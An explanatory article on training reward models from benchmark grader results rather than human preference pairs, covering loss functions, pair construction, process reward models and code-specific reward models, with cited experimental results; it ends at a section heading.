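# Training reward models from benchmark results when human preference data are missing

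## What is a reward model, and why might benchmark results replace human judgements?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for better responses. Some authors call it a preference model. Developers of large language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models in place of human judges because no team of people could rate every response that a training run produces.

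Reward models are usually trained on a large collection of human judgements, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Many specialised fields have no such collection, but they do have benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for scoring responses. A developer can take two responses from a benchmark, label the higher-scoring one as better, and train on that label without collecting human judgements. The result is a benchmark-trained reward model, as opposed to a human-preference reward model, whose labels come mainly from people.

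### What the scores are for

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A developer samples N responses to one prompt, say 16, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This improves the choice among responses without changing the language model that produced them.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, describe the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example prompts and responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, have annotators rank each pair, and train a reward model on the rankings. Finally, an optimisation algorithm samples responses from the policy over and over and adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become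 more likely. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the fine-tuned model from the start of the process. The second term measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, training could push the policy towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly.

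### How a reward model learns from pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. To get from two numbers to a prediction about which response wins, they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

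$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss for a pair, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the correct ordering:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}}\big)$$

If the reward model gives the better response 1.2 and the worse one 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the model predicts a 69% chance that the better response wins, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the label were reversed, the labelled ordering would have a probability of 0.31 and the loss would be about 1.17. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. A confident mistake produces a large correction. A pair already ranked correctly by three points has a loss of about 0.05 and produces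 hardly any correction.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss of 0.37, so scores trained this way have no natural zero, and a score of 1.2 on its own does not mean "probably correct". The loss also does not depend on where the label came from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) defines preference data broadly enough to include rankings by people, rankings from known right answers and rankings by other language models. A benchmark label can therefore replace a human label without any change to the mathematics, but it is harder to establish whether the two labels mean the same thing.

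### Where the labels come from

The main reason for looking beyond human labels is their cost. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) says that collecting human preference data is slow, labour-intensive and a bottleneck for good reward models. The data are also noisy and, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) points out, often rely on language models' judgements anyway. Specialised fields cost more because they require experts. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a project on medical question answering, needed medical experts to compare answers, and they found no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss cannot learn an ordering from a tie, so much of that expensive labour is of no use for a reward model trained with that loss.

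A benchmark consists of prompts, a grader, and the scores the grader assigns. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a typical grader for mathematics. The prompt instructs the language model to put its final answer inside a box. The grader finds the last boxed expression in the response, parses it as a number, and returns 1 if it equals the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

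Other subjects need different graders, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four. One requires the answer string to match exactly. Another checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, such as 1/2 and 0.5. For programming exercises, the grader runs the code and passes it only if every test case passes. For several sets of factual, scientific and medical questions, a second language model compares the response with the reference answer and replies yes or no. This last grader is also automatic, but it can be wrong because it relies on a model's interpretation of the text.

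In chip design, grading is easier than human comparison. Engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog and check them with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks the outputs. Collecting human preference pairs would mean hiring hardware engineers to read two designs side by side, and a timing fault is easy to miss when reading. In *VERIRL*, Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025) used simulation instead. They filtered a public collection of more than 700,000 Verilog problems down to about 53,000 and gave each problem between five and ten testbenches. A language model then produced ten designs per problem, and each design's pass rate was the share of testbenches it passed. Two designs became a preference pair if the better one passed more than 80%, the worse one passed at least one testbench, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points.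 For example, a design that passed nine of ten testbenches would pair with one that passed four. Teng and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The graded tasks had to be prepared first. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, rewrote the problem statements and generated the testbenches, so the labels are only as reliable as its output. According to *QiMeng-SALV* (2025), Verilog training datasets lack testbenches, and its method compares new designs with reference designs on random inputs. *Insights from Verification* (2025) also relies on automatically generated testbenches, but it turns the results into preference pairs and trains the policy on them directly, without a reward model. In a specialised field, using benchmark results may well depend on somebody being able to build the benchmark.

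### Using the grader directly, or training on its verdicts

A developer with a working grader can skip the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this practice "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the response and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and none otherwise. A verifiable reward is a training reward that comes directly from a grader.

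The same verdicts can also be used to train a judge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes two kinds of training. The first teaches a model to solve problems by rewarding it when its answer matches the reference. The second teaches the model to judge solutions by giving it a problem with a candidate solution and rewarding it when its judgement agrees with the label. A benchmark-trained reward model also judges solutions, but it is separate from the model that produces them.

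Why bother with the extra component? The best reason, to my mind's eye of the practical developer, is reach.

 

*RLPR* (2025) notes that verifiable rewards work only in domains with a robust checker. Even there, each prompt needs its own answer key or tests, whereas a trained reward model needs only the prompt and the response. *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026), for example, labels candidate database queries by running them on benchmark questions, trains a reward model on the labels, and uses it for best-of-N selection. A user's new question comes with no reference query, so the candidates can't be checked against the right answer, but the reward model can still score them.

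Running tests also takes time and computing infrastructure. Teng and colleagues scored designs with their reward model during reinforcement learning because simulation requires a lot of computation. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that its reward model selects programs about as well as unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) at ten times the speed, but notes that earlier reward models for code often made reinforcement learning unstable. Predicting test results instead of running the tests also loses some accuracy. *RM -RF* (2026) predicts from source code alone whether newly generated tests will run and whether they will improve a test suite. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, is 0.69.

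The remaining reason is that a reward model gives graded scores. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) object in *SWE-RM* that a pass/fail signal cannot separate two attempts that both pass or both fail. Their reward model reads the trajectory, the full record of a software agent's steps on a task, and compares the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no" to produce a score between 0 and 1. Such scores help only if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the attempts with a score of 0.9 are correct. Because the training labels were pass or fail, scores of 0.95 and 0.80 only estimate which attempt is likelier to pass. The tests never measured whether one passing attempt was better written than another.

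### Two papers from 2021

The idea of training a judge on automatically checked answers goes back at least to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems with written solutions, and used about 7,500 of them for training. They fine-tuned a language model briefly on these, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution only by whether it reached the right final answer. This produced roughly 750,000 labels without anyone having to compare two solutions, although people had written the problems and their answers.

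Cobbe and colleagues trained their reward model, which they called a verifier, to score one solution at a time rather than learn from pairs. Training pushed the score towards 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, so the score estimated the probability that a solution was correct. At test time they sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the highest-scoring one. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier.

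The same paper reports early problems with verifiers. They did not help when the training set was small, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to overfitting to the right answers before the verifier had learned what sound reasoning looks like. Some solutions reached the right number through faulty reasoning and still counted as correct, which is called a false pass. Performance rose as the number of samples grew to 400 and then fell, probably because a wider search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. This is over-optimisation, in which a developer pushes the reward model's score so far that real quality stops improving or drops. A large solution-writing model with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics rather than a thorough check.

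Two months later, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported less encouraging results for correctness labels. The Anthropic team asked when learning from comparisons beats imitating good examples. For code, they collected about 500,000 Python functions with tests, discarded the original code, had language models write new versions, and paired versions that passed with versions that failed. A preference model trained on these pairs was barely better at picking working code than a model trained to imitate the versions that passed. The preference model did far better than imitation on data with a real ranking, such as pairs of summaries that human workers had ordered by quality.

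Askell and colleagues suggested that the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues did so much better because their own imitation baseline was unusually strong, as their code models had already trained on a great deal of Python, whereas the maths experiments had only thousands of training problems. If that is right, correctness labels should help most where the underlying model has learned least about the field, though neither paper tested this directly.

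Askell and colleagues also tried to use scarce human preference data more efficiently. They first trained preference models on millions of existing comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the forum Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, then fine-tuned them on a small dataset for the target task. The extra stage helped considerably when that dataset was small, at least for models above about a billion parameters. It helped more when they converted each ranking into separate good/bad judgements of the two texts. The good/bad format was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ranked format with 500 fine-tuning pairs, and about 2 points more accurate with 5,000. They suggested that a detailed ranking learned from forum popularity may conflict with the ranking the new task requires, so the model has to unlearn it.

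The experiment supports using yes/no labels to prepare a model for learning human preferences, but it leaves open whether pass/fail benchmark results would transfer as well. Its good/bad labels came from forum votes and edits, which already reflect what people liked.

### Predicting correctness and predicting preference

A reward model can be built to predict whether a response is correct or which response people would choose. These predictions often agree, but two correct solutions to the same equation get the same score under an answer key even if one is five clear lines and the other is three rambling pages. Most readers would prefer the clear one. Malik and colleagues distinguish tests of reward models that measure accuracy on questions with known answers from tests that measure agreement with the choices of people or of language-model judges.

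*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the mathematics of reinforcement learning to control theory, where a system has a clear definition of success, such as using the least energy, and the same state and action always earn the same reward. Human preferences change over time and differ between people, and a model of them has no explicit optimum. A benchmark score looks much more like the control engineer's reward than like a preference. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found gaps between what programs can verify and what people prefer, even in mathematics and software engineering. A grader provides evidence only about correctness, so a claim that a benchmark-trained reward model predicts preference needs to be checked against choices people actually made.

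## How are answer keys turned into preference pairs?

A developer starts with questions that have known answers and samples several responses to each from a language model. A grader compares each final answer with the key. If a question has both correct and incorrect responses, the developer pairs a correct one with an incorrect one and labels the correct one as better. Five correct and three incorrect responses to a question give 15 possible pairs. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. An open language model called Mixtral wrote several solutions to each problem, and grading them produced 4,141 pairs.

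The preference label means only that one final answer matched the key and the other did not, so an error in the key can reverse the label. For programs, the pass rate replaces the key, as it did for the Verilog designs.

### Why both responses must answer the same question

Correct responses come mostly from easy questions and incorrect ones mostly from hard questions. If a developer paired responses to different questions, a reward model could order most pairs correctly by estimating how hard each question is, without checking the responses. Estimating difficulty doesn't help with best-of-N selection, because every candidate answers the same question.

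Pairing within a question removes the shortcut. Suppose the score has one part that depends only on the question $x$ and another that depends on the response $y$ as well:

$$r(x,y)=b(x)+q(x,y)$$

For a correct response $y^+$ and an incorrect response $y^-$ to the same question, the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=q(x,y^+)-q(x,y^-)$$

The term $b(x)$ cancels, so learning it does not reduce the loss. Training therefore leaves $b(x)$ undetermined, and scores on different questions are not comparable. A model trained on single responses with correct/incorrect labels, like the OpenAI verifier of 2021, is meant to produce scores that are comparable across questions. But it can reduce its loss by estimating how difficult each question is, because difficulty predicts correctness. Preventing this would require equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses within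 each question, not just overall.

### Which questions yield pairs

A question yields a pair only if its responses are mixed. Let $n$ be the number of responses and $p$ the probability that any one of them is correct, and assume that the responses are independent. All $n$ are correct with probability $p^n$, and all are incorrect with probability $(1-p)^n$. These outcomes exclude each other, so the chance of getting at least one pair is

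$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

The formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so a question the model almost always gets right yields as few preference pairs as one it almost always gets wrong.

| Chance that one response is correct | 4 responses | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

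Nearly solved and nearly impossible benchmarks therefore yield few pairs, but a benchmark can also yield few pairs when a model's average score is 50%. If the model has an even chance on every question, eight responses per question yield pairs for 99% of the questions. If it gets half the questions right 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, only 8% of the questions yield pairs.

Sampling more responses recovers some hard questions, but it takes a lot of computation. At $p=0.01$, going from 8 to 64 responses raises the yield from 0.08 to 0.47, while the number of responses generated per usable question rises from about 104 to about 135. Changing the model that writes the responses may take less computation, since a weaker model makes more mistakes on an easy benchmark and a stronger one solves more of a hard benchmark. However, if a strong model wrote most of the correct responses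 and a weak one most of the incorrect ones, the reward model could learn to tell the two models apart by style. For this reason, Saha and colleagues took both responses in each pair from the same model when they built a test set of response pairs.

The number of correct–incorrect pairs varies with a question's difficulty. If a model samples $n$ responses and each is correct with probability $p$, the expected number of pairs is $n(n-1)p(1-p)$. For eight responses, that is 14 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.55 at $p=0.01$. Keeping every pair therefore gives moderately difficult questions far more weight than very easy or very hard ones, and the pairs from one question repeat the same few responses. Keeping only one pair per question, or capping the number, limits the imbalance.

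### The Reward Reasoning Model

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) applied the recipe on a large scale to train judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. The researchers took questions with checkable answers from four collections, WebInstruct-verified, Skywork-OR1, Big-Math-RL and DAPO-Math. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large model known for its long written reasoning, produced several responses to each question. A rule-based grader marked each response correct or incorrect, and each question with both kinds of response supplied a pair containing one of each. The researchers removed the intermediate thinking from the responses, so the judge compared only the finished answers.

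This gave about 180,000 pairs, or 43% of a training set of roughly 420,000. The rest were 80,000 pairs from the Skywork-Reward collection, 80,000 from Tülu 3, and 80,000 that the researchers generated from Tülu 3 prompts and labeled with GPT-4o.

The judge was trained without example judgements to copy. It received a question and two responses, wrote its reasoning, and chose a winner, with no ties allowed. Its reward was +1 for choosing the response labelled better and −1 otherwise. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of 16 judgements on the same pair and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The yield formula applies again, with $p$ now being the judge's chance of picking the right response. The judge learns nothing from a pair it gets right in all 16 attempts or wrong in all 16.

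This kind of judge compares only two responses at a time, so best-of-N selection requires a series of comparisons. A knockout tournament among 32 candidates takes 31. Another method is to compare many pairs and convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. Comparing every pair of 32 candidates takes 496 comparisons, but a sample of them can be enough.

The 32-billion-parameter judge, RRM-32B, picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time on average when given 32 candidate responses per question from MATH, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions). GPT-4o did so 56.0% of the time, and a 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model from the Skywork series 55.8%. On RewardBench, a test of about 3,000 response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, the Skywork model scored higher overall, with 94.3% to RRM-32B's 91.2%, although RRM-32B led slightly in the reasoning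 category.

The judge also worked as a training signal. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on WebInstruct questions without giving it the answers. They sampled eight responses per question, had RRM-32B compare each with four others, and used the resulting Elo ratings as rewards. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily. However, this was an easy test for the judge because it had trained on pairs from the verified version of WebInstruct, so the questions were at least similar and some may have been the same.

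Answer keys probably account for less of this success than their 43% share of the training set suggests, because the researchers did not sample the set evenly. For RRM-32B, they drew from Skywork-Reward, Tülu 3, the GPT-4o labels and the answer-key pairs in the ratio 5:1:1:1, so answer-key pairs made up one-eighth of its training data. The mix they describe for the 7-billion-parameter judge, RRM-7B, contains no answer-key pairs. Yet RRM-7B picked a correct MATH response 82.0% of the time, against 56.3% for the much larger Skywork model. A good part of the judges' skill at mathematics must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely from the DeepSeek-R1 models that the researchers started with.

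### Judges trained on answer-key pairs alone

Saha and colleagues ran a cleaner test in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. Their full system, EvalPlanner, was trained on pairs from both MATH and WildChat, a collection of real user requests. For the ablation, they used only 2,500 MATH problems and relied on the answer key to determine which solution in each pair was better. They started with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0% on RewardBench before this training.

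When Saha and colleagues trained the model to output only the verdict, its score rose to 86.2%. Training it to imitate written judgements that had ended in the right verdict gave 86.8%. Teaching it to tell good judgements from bad ones produced a much larger gain, to 90.5%. For each pair of responses, the model wrote five evaluation plans and carried out each plan eight times, four times with the responses in each order. The researchers then matched judgements that reached the right verdict with judgements that reached the wrong one and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that makes preferred texts more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

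Here the answer key supplied labels first for the solutions and then for the judgements about them. A few thousand mathematics pairs can therefore improve a general judge by several points with no human comparisons. The training method seems to matter more than the labels alone, since the same problems gave a gain of 2.2 points with bare verdicts and 6.5 with the full method. Saha and colleagues report only the overall RewardBench score for this experiment, so the gain could lie mainly in the reasoning category, which is closest to the training data. Adding 2,500 WildChat pairs raised the score to 92.3%, though this doubled the amount of data as well as broadening it.

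In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on nearly the same mixture with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. No human labelled any of the 22,000 pairs. J1 is only partly an example of a judge built from answer keys, because 5,000 of the pairs came from MATH and the other 17,000 came from WildChat. For the WildChat pairs, a language model altered the user's request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse response to the original request.

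Whitehouse and colleagues tested separately how well J1 recognises correct answers and how well it predicts human preferences. They used Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has one set of pairs graded by benchmarks and another that people judged on the website Chatbot Arena. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on the benchmark-graded pairs, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the human-judged pairs, even though most of its training pairs came from ordinary chat requests. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved by about four points on both.

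### Scores, yes/no answers and written reasoning

The same answer-key labels can train three forms of reward model. A scalar scorer outputs a number through an added layer, as in the original RLHF recipe. A yes/no classifier keeps the language model's ordinary text output. It receives a question and a response, followed by "Is the answer correct?", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". A reasoning judge writes a critique before answering yes or no. The classifier and the reasoning judge can also compare two responses and name the better one.

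Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, compared all three on tasks with known answers. Their scalar scorer learned from single solutions, as the OpenAI verifier did, with the loss

$$\ell=-\log r(x,y^+)-\log\big(1-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ lies between 0 and 1. The classifier learned to give "Yes" a high probability after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. To train the reasoning judge, they needed written critiques, which an answer key does not supply. For the grade-school problems of GSM8K, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write critiques with a reference solution in front of it, and kept those whose verdict agreed with the known label.

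One of their examples shows how reasoning helps. A man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus two other services that normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. The candidate solution misses the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concludes that he saves $42. The scalar scorer gave this solution 0.999. The reasoning judge recomputed the bundle price, found the mistake and gave the solution 0.0015.

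Across the experiments, the classifier performed about as well as the scalar scorer or slightly better, so changing the output from a number to a word made little difference. The reasoning judge clearly outperformed both, and its lead grew when the test was harder than the training data. After training only on grade-school mathematics, it scored 91.1% in best-of-N selection on the elementary mathematics questions of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 90.6% for the scalar scorer. On abstract algebra, the reasoning judge scored 53.5% and the scalar scorer 50%.

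On MATH, the judge matched the scalar scorer's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. The saving is smaller than it looks because Zhang and colleagues normally averaged the judge's score over 32 separate critiques of each solution, so judging 32 candidates means writing 1,024 critiques. Unlike the scalar scorer, the judge also benefited from Gemini's critiques and additional training on writing correct solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

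The comparison in *Reward Reasoning Model* is better controlled in this respect, because it includes a second set of judges trained from the same base models on the same data to name the winner immediately. In RewardBench's reasoning category, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 98.3% with written reasoning and 90.9% without it. In the category of difficult chat requests, it scored 81.1% with written reasoning and 85.1% without it. Written reasoning seems to help most when the task itself requires reasoning.

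Mahan and colleagues found a much larger difference when they tested judges on a different dataset from the one used for training. They trained several 8-billion-parameter models on UltraInteract, a set of pairs about mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs from the same set, the scalar scorer and the classifier both reached about 94%, ahead of the reasoning judge at 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning category, the scalar scorer fell below 50%, which is below chance, while the classifier scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge 87.2%. The same starting model, prompted to reason about the two responses but given no judge training, scored 76.6%, higher than both the trained scalar scorer and the trained classifier.

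Zhang and colleagues found less cause for concern about scalar scorers, but their harder tests were still in mathematics. A developer who tests only on held-out questions from the training benchmark could easily choose the form of reward model that fails elsewhere. Reasoning did not fully prevent such failures either. Mahan and colleagues' reasoning judge scored 75.0% on the other RewardBench categories, three percentage points below the untrained model.

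Another choice is whether the judge compares two responses or scores each alone. Judges that compare pairs are prone to position bias, meaning that their verdict can change when the responses swap places. The 70-billion-parameter version of J1 was right on 72.9% of the benchmark-graded pairs in one order, but on only 61.2% in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues reduced the problem in the smaller model by rewarding it only when its verdict was correct in both orders. They also trained a judge that reads one response, reasons about it and gives a score from 0 to 10. The training data were still pairs, and the judge was rewarded when the better response got the higher score. This version was right on 65.0% of the pairs. Order could not affect it because it scores each response separately, but it gave both responses the same score in 13.7% of cases.

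### Labels for single steps

A correct–incorrect pair does not show where a solution went wrong. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, the "incorrect" label also covers the six good steps before it. A process reward model scores each step separately, and the obvious way to train one is to have people mark every step. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used the answer key instead. The method cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model complete it several times, and checks how often the completions reach the right final answer. A step that often leads to the right answer is presumably sound.

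*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out the two usual ways of turning the completions into a label. With $K$ completions whose final answers are $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and a correct answer $a^*$, the soft label for step $t$ is the share that are correct:

$$\hat y_t^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k=a^*]$$

The hard label for a step is 1 if at least one completion from that step is correct and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction of completions that are correct, so if three of eight are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The process reward model learns to predict the label from the question and the solution up to that step, so this method uses the answer key without forming pairs. It needs far more sampling than grading whole solutions, since labelling ten steps with eight completions each takes 80 extra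 completions.

In early work, reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd's step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the scores to choose among several solutions raised accuracy to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH.

Later work found the labels to be noisy because the completions measure how likely a particular model is to finish correctly from a given point, not whether the last step was right. A weak model may fail every time after a valid first step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. If its true success rate is 10%, eight completions all fail 43% of the time, and the hard label then marks the valid step as wrong. A wrong step can also be labeled correct when the model recovers from the mistake or reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise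 mainly to the limitations of the completing model and notes a significant gap in effectiveness between these synthetic labels and human ones.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) measured how often the labels disagree with another source. The researchers took 860,000 samples labelled by repeated completion and had a language model independently look for the faulty step. They kept only the samples where both methods agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40%. A process reward model trained on these found errors much better on ProcessBench, a test of step-by-step checking, than one trained on all the repeated-completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. The three models hardly differed in best-of-N selection, so a developer using only that measure would not have noticed the bad labels.

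Another way to handle the noise is to keep the uncertainty in the label. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains directly on the soft labels, so a step with a 50% success rate pulls the reward model's score towards 0.5 rather than 0 or 1. This avoids treating a doubtful estimate as certain, but it cannot correct an estimate that is low because the model completing the solutions is weak.

It is also unclear whether step labels are worth the effort when a judge can reason through a whole solution. *Reward Reasoning Model* compared its judges with two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B, on choosing among eight solutions to each MATH problem. Choosing the most common answer, without a reward model, was correct 86.8% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 91.7%. The process reward models scored 87.8% and 88.5%, while the reasoning judges scored 88.7% with 7 billion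 parameters and 90.4% with 32 billion. The reasoning judges learned only from labels on whole responses, but they generated far more text per decision.

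## How well does this work for code and software agents?

A reward model trained on program test results is usually better than a general-purpose one at picking a working program from a batch. But in reinforcement learning, some of these reward models have produced worse policies than using the tests that supplied their labels directly as the reward, while others have produced better ones.

### Making pairs from invented tests

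Most programming questions come without tests, so *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate them. The researchers started with about 124,000 Python questions from three public collections. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question as a clearly specified exercise and wrote about 20 tests based on the program's expected behavior. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote one solution to each question, and the researchers deleted every test that the solution failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

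This filter cannot establish that a test is correct. If the stronger model's solution is wrong, the filter deletes correct tests and keeps wrong ones that match that solution. Zeng and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that the surviving tests are at least consistent with one another, so they all describe the same program.

The researchers then sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model they would later turn into the reward model, and measured each program's pass rate. A preference pair had to meet the same thresholds as in the Verilog project *VERIRL*. With $s$ for the pass rate, they are

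$$s_{\text{better}}>0.8,\qquad s_{\text{better}}-s_{\text{worse}}>0.4,\qquad s_{\text{worse}}>0$$

Suppose five programs have pass rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The rule keeps three of the ten possible pairs: 1.0 with 0.55, 1.0 with 0.45, and 0.9 with 0.45. It rejects 0.9 with 0.55 because the gap of 0.35 is too small. It excludes every pair containing the program that scored 0, because Zeng and colleagues found that a pass rate of zero often came from a small syntax error or a missing software package. Nearly half of the questions produced no pairs, and the other 46,618 produced 307,509.

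Under this rule, the "better" program may still fail almost a fifth of its tests. *CodeScaler* used a stricter rule, in which the better program must pass every test and the worse one must fail at least one, and reports that the 0.8 threshold gave worse results in both selection and reinforcement learning. Its problems came from DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems with verified tests. A strict rule does more harm when a model wrote the tests, because a correct program can fail a wrong test. If each of 16 tests had a 2% chance of being wrong, 28% of questions would have at least one wrong test. The strict rule may therefore suit verified tests, but a looser threshold may be better when a model wrote them.

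Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, had earlier tried to do without a stronger model. Their coding model wrote several programs and several tests for each question, and they ran every program against every test. For the preferred response, they paired the program that passed the most tests with the hardest test it passed. For the rejected response, they chose the easiest test that at least one program failed and, of the programs that failed it, the one that passed the fewest tests overall. Each response also stated that its program should satisfy the attached test. The preferred program passes its test and the rejected one fails, even if the tests are wrong for the question.

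Liu and colleagues trained the policy directly on these pairs, without a reward model, but their figures show how little information such pairs can contain. According to tests from a much larger model, the preferred program was correct in 51.9% of pairs and the rejected one in 16.7%. In 36.9% of pairs, the preferred program was correct and the rejected one incorrect. The order was therefore backwards in only about 1.7% of pairs, but in about 61% the programs were both right or both wrong, so the label presented a tie as a preference. Even so, DPO on these pairs raised StarCoder2-15B-Instruct from 72.0% to 74.4% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, while DPO on pairs made without the selection and attached tests lowered it to 70.1%. Those simpler pairs gave slightly better results on MBPP, another set of basic exercises.

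### Choosing among finished programs

Zeng and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter reward model, AceCodeRM-7B, on programs written by three language models. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the language model writes a single program by choosing the most likely next token at every step. This is a harder baseline than a random sample because greedy programs are usually better than sampled ones.

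A reward model trained on test results chose among 16 programs that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for each question. Its choices averaged 47.7% across the benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for greedy decoding. The best of three general-purpose reward models, which has 27 billion parameters, reached 42.5%, and one of the others scored below greedy decoding. The smaller model learned something about code from test results that the general-purpose models had not learned from general preference data.

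With 64 programs per question, at least one program was correct for 72.3% of questions, but the reward model selected a correct one for 49.3%. It therefore closed about 27% of the gap between greedy decoding and a perfect selector.

The benefit also shrank as the model writing the programs got stronger. With 64 candidates, selection added 13.8 points for Mistral-7B, 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.6 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The reward model was trained from the Qwen model, so part of the gain with Mistral and Llama probably came from Qwen's greater coding ability. The 2.6-point gain is a stricter test because the reward model started with no advantage over the model that wrote the programs.

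Two further experiments tested the effects of the labels and of the reward model's starting model. Filtering the tests used for labeling raised the average for Llama's programs from 45.2% to 47.7%, but added only one point for the Qwen model's programs. Changing the starting model mattered more. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B reached only 41.6% on Llama's programs, barely above greedy decoding, and 54.0% on the Qwen model's programs, below greedy decoding's 55.2%. Because the method samples programs from the starting model, this change may have altered the training pairs as well. Still, test results seem to be of limited use for training a reward model when its starting model is weak at code.

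### Using the reward model in place of its tests

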